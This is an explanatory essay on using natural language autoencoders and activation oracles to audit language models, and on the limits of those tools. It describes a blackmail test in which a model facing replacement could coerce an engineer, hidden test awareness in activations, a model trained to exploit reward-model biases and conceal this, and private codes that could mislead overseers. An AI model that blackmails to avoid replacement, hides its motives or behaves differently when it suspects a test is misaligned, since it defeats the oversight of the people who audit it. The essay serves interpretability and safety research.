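Anthropic used an NLA to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the transcript Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

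To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another model graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as test-aware if any of its 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as test-aware. In seven of those ten, the model's own text never expressed awareness of a test. The blackmail evaluation was the only one in which its text expressed such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts.

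The 5% line comes from real coding sessions, where the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 14%, so an evaluation just above the line is weak evidence. Small grading errors also add up, because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently, it would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the percentages only to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

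Nobody can observe what the model believes, so they checked whether the measure moved as it should when they changed the conditions:

- **Real use:** The measure was low in ordinary conversations and coding sessions.
- **Steering:** The researchers computed a direction by comparing activations on a prompt that mentions testing with activations on a similar prompt that doesn't. In all six evaluations they tried, adding this direction to the model's activations raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.
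- **Realism:** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more natural. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were within noise.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an activation could represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark, and would then respond to these changes in the same way. The steering check has a similar problem. Its direction came from a prompt about testing, so a verbalizer that reports any mention of testing would pass, whatever the model believed. The checks are good evidence that Opus 4.6's activations distinguish tests from real use and that the NLA can put this into words, but they don't settle whether the model believes it is being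 tested. Anthropic's earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to answering that question, because weakening similar directions changed how often the model misbehaved.

In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own text did. They didn't mention suspicion even next to passages where Opus 4.6 openly wrote that it suspected a test. So when a description doesn't mention suspicion, an auditor can't infer that the model has none.

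### Using descriptions to audit a model

The NLA has also helped researchers find causes of model behavior that they could confirm without it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

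In another case, a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often.

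Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the description captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld suggest instead that the difference carries the content of the edit into the model, which then behaves as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalised. The effect also doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

For a more systematic test, the researchers had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the reward models that score AI answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

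Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large set of learned directions, did not reliably do better than agents without one. The NLA helped agents connect the model's odd habits to their common cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

This success depended partly on the choice of layer. The researchers used one where earlier work had found a representation of reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

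The NLA also started as a copy of the model being audited, so its weights already contained information about the fictional study. The verbalizer might have decoded the hidden motive from the activation, or the activation might only have triggered what the weights already stored about the study. Either would help an auditor find out what the model has learned, but only the first would show what the model was representing at that moment.

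### Whose knowledge the text contains

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied this problem in tools that came before NLAs. They asked factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, and compared a verbalizer that read a model's activations with the same kind of model reading only the original text. Both averaged 64% accuracy with Llama, while with Ministral the verbalizer averaged 61% and the text reader 68%. When the verbalizer knew facts that the model under study did not, it often answered from its own knowledge. So a correct answer about an activation may come from recovering the input text and reasoning about it, which any reader of the text could do.

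This can't explain everything NLAs produce. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The paper used the same text with three versions of a model, each with a different secret, and the same NLA gave three different answers. Since the text and the verbalizer were the same each time, the differences must have come from the activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also find that an NLA can be reused on lightly fine-tuned copies of its model. Reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models they tested.

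Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions contain knowledge that a model doesn't report when asked. They had the small open model Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its activations than when given the document itself. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate still with only the document. The stronger model got more from the text than the NLA got from the weaker model's activations, much as GPT-4o matched the deception probes by reading transcripts.

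NLAs have been less useful for finding out why a model gave an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had three AI systems predict whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Using only transcripts, the systems reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.82, and none improved when given an NLA. Bazzani and Mossing tried to tell from descriptions whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Their scores stopped rising early in training, and improving the NLA did not help. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. If so, translating activations into text won't recover the influences that models leave out of their written explanations.

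### Invented details and private codes

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. The researchers recommend reading descriptions for their themes and confirming any finding by another method.

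Šekrst and Geld point out that this advice is hardest to follow in the cases that matter most. A researcher can check a description of a rhyme or a translation error, but has no independent record of whether a released model has a hidden goal.

Bazzani and Mossing substantially reduced false claims by adding a reward from another model, which judged whether the claims were true of the source text. They used this reward only for the last 50 rounds of training, because using it throughout made the descriptions vague and hedged. With this reward, training again depends partly on a reader's judgment, and penalising errors a reader can recognise would be expected to encourage vagueness. The judge also can't check claims about the model's goals or reasoning, so the descriptions may become more accurate about the text but not about the model.

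A description could also carry information in a code that people can't see. If the verbalizer wrote "formal tone" whenever an activation represented unsafe code, and the reconstructor learned to interpret it that way, the reconstruction would be good but the description would mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their passages and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

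*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows that private codes can still develop. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace listings, where he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements. When he replaced it with one that had never trained with the verbalizer, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements continued to work. An auditor could test a larger NLA the same way.

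### Activation oracles and the return of the question

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training oracles for four models on about a million examples. Training took only 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B. Someone who suspects a problem can ask the oracle about it directly instead of waiting for a description to mention it.

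But a question's wording can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes of wording shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%, and they argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence than an answer to a leading question. Suppose, with invented figures, that an oracle answers "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" in 80% of cases where the model does think so and 40% of cases where it doesn't. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If an NLA mentions Russian unprompted in 30% of the first cases and 0.5% of the second, the ratio for a mention is 60. However, the NLA would miss 70% of the first cases, so the lack of a mention would be weak evidence that the model doesn't think the user is Russian.

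Researchers can correct for some effects of wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options and averages the results. If "evaluation" scores 1 point higher than "deployment" in the first order and 3 points higher in the second, the average is 2, and any constant bias toward the option named last cancels out. Swapping the options doesn't help if the question is the wrong one to ask.

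Oracles also make many errors. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026), four oracles answered correctly on 17% to 65% of samples. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists faults including vague answers, invented claims and the lack of a way to verify an answer.

NLAs reduce the reader's influence but don't remove it. As with a probe, someone has to choose which layer and tokens to examine. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Someone also has to decide what a description must contain to count as test awareness.

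### Whether good reconstruction shows that the text is true

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Their hypothetical description contains two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the first claim alone, in which case the second could be false without raising the reconstruction error.

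*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on a released NLA for a Qwen model, using the reconstructor to measure how well different descriptions matched an activation. The NLA's own description matched better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when another model changed a single claim, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright", the original matched better than the altered version only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47 to 73%, which includes chance).

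The geometry helps to explain the difference. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word moved it by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. For small angles like these, Pythagoras' theorem gives a good approximation to the new error:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The false claim adds only about 0.06 degrees to the reconstruction error, whereas a description of a different activation adds nearly 24. The error therefore makes it easy to detect a description that belongs to another conversation, but hard to detect a single false claim.

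The result comes from only one NLA and 35 conversations, and it covers only claims that anyone could check against the conversation. Denamganaï also assumes that the NLA's original descriptions are true. Since NLAs often invent details, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the score towards 50%.

Dingeto reached a similar conclusion with a different test. In a released NLA for Qwen, he reversed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that only about 2% of them clearly affected the reconstruction. The test misses many real effects: in a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true share would be about 7%, which is still small.

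Better reconstruction doesn't reliably make the text more useful either. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind mathematical answers. They suggest that training can replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

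Denamganaï proposes also rewarding NLAs for distinguishing true descriptions from similar false ones. A developer could use the transcript to label claims about a conversation as true or false, but would first need another way to find out which claims about a model's plans or intentions were true.
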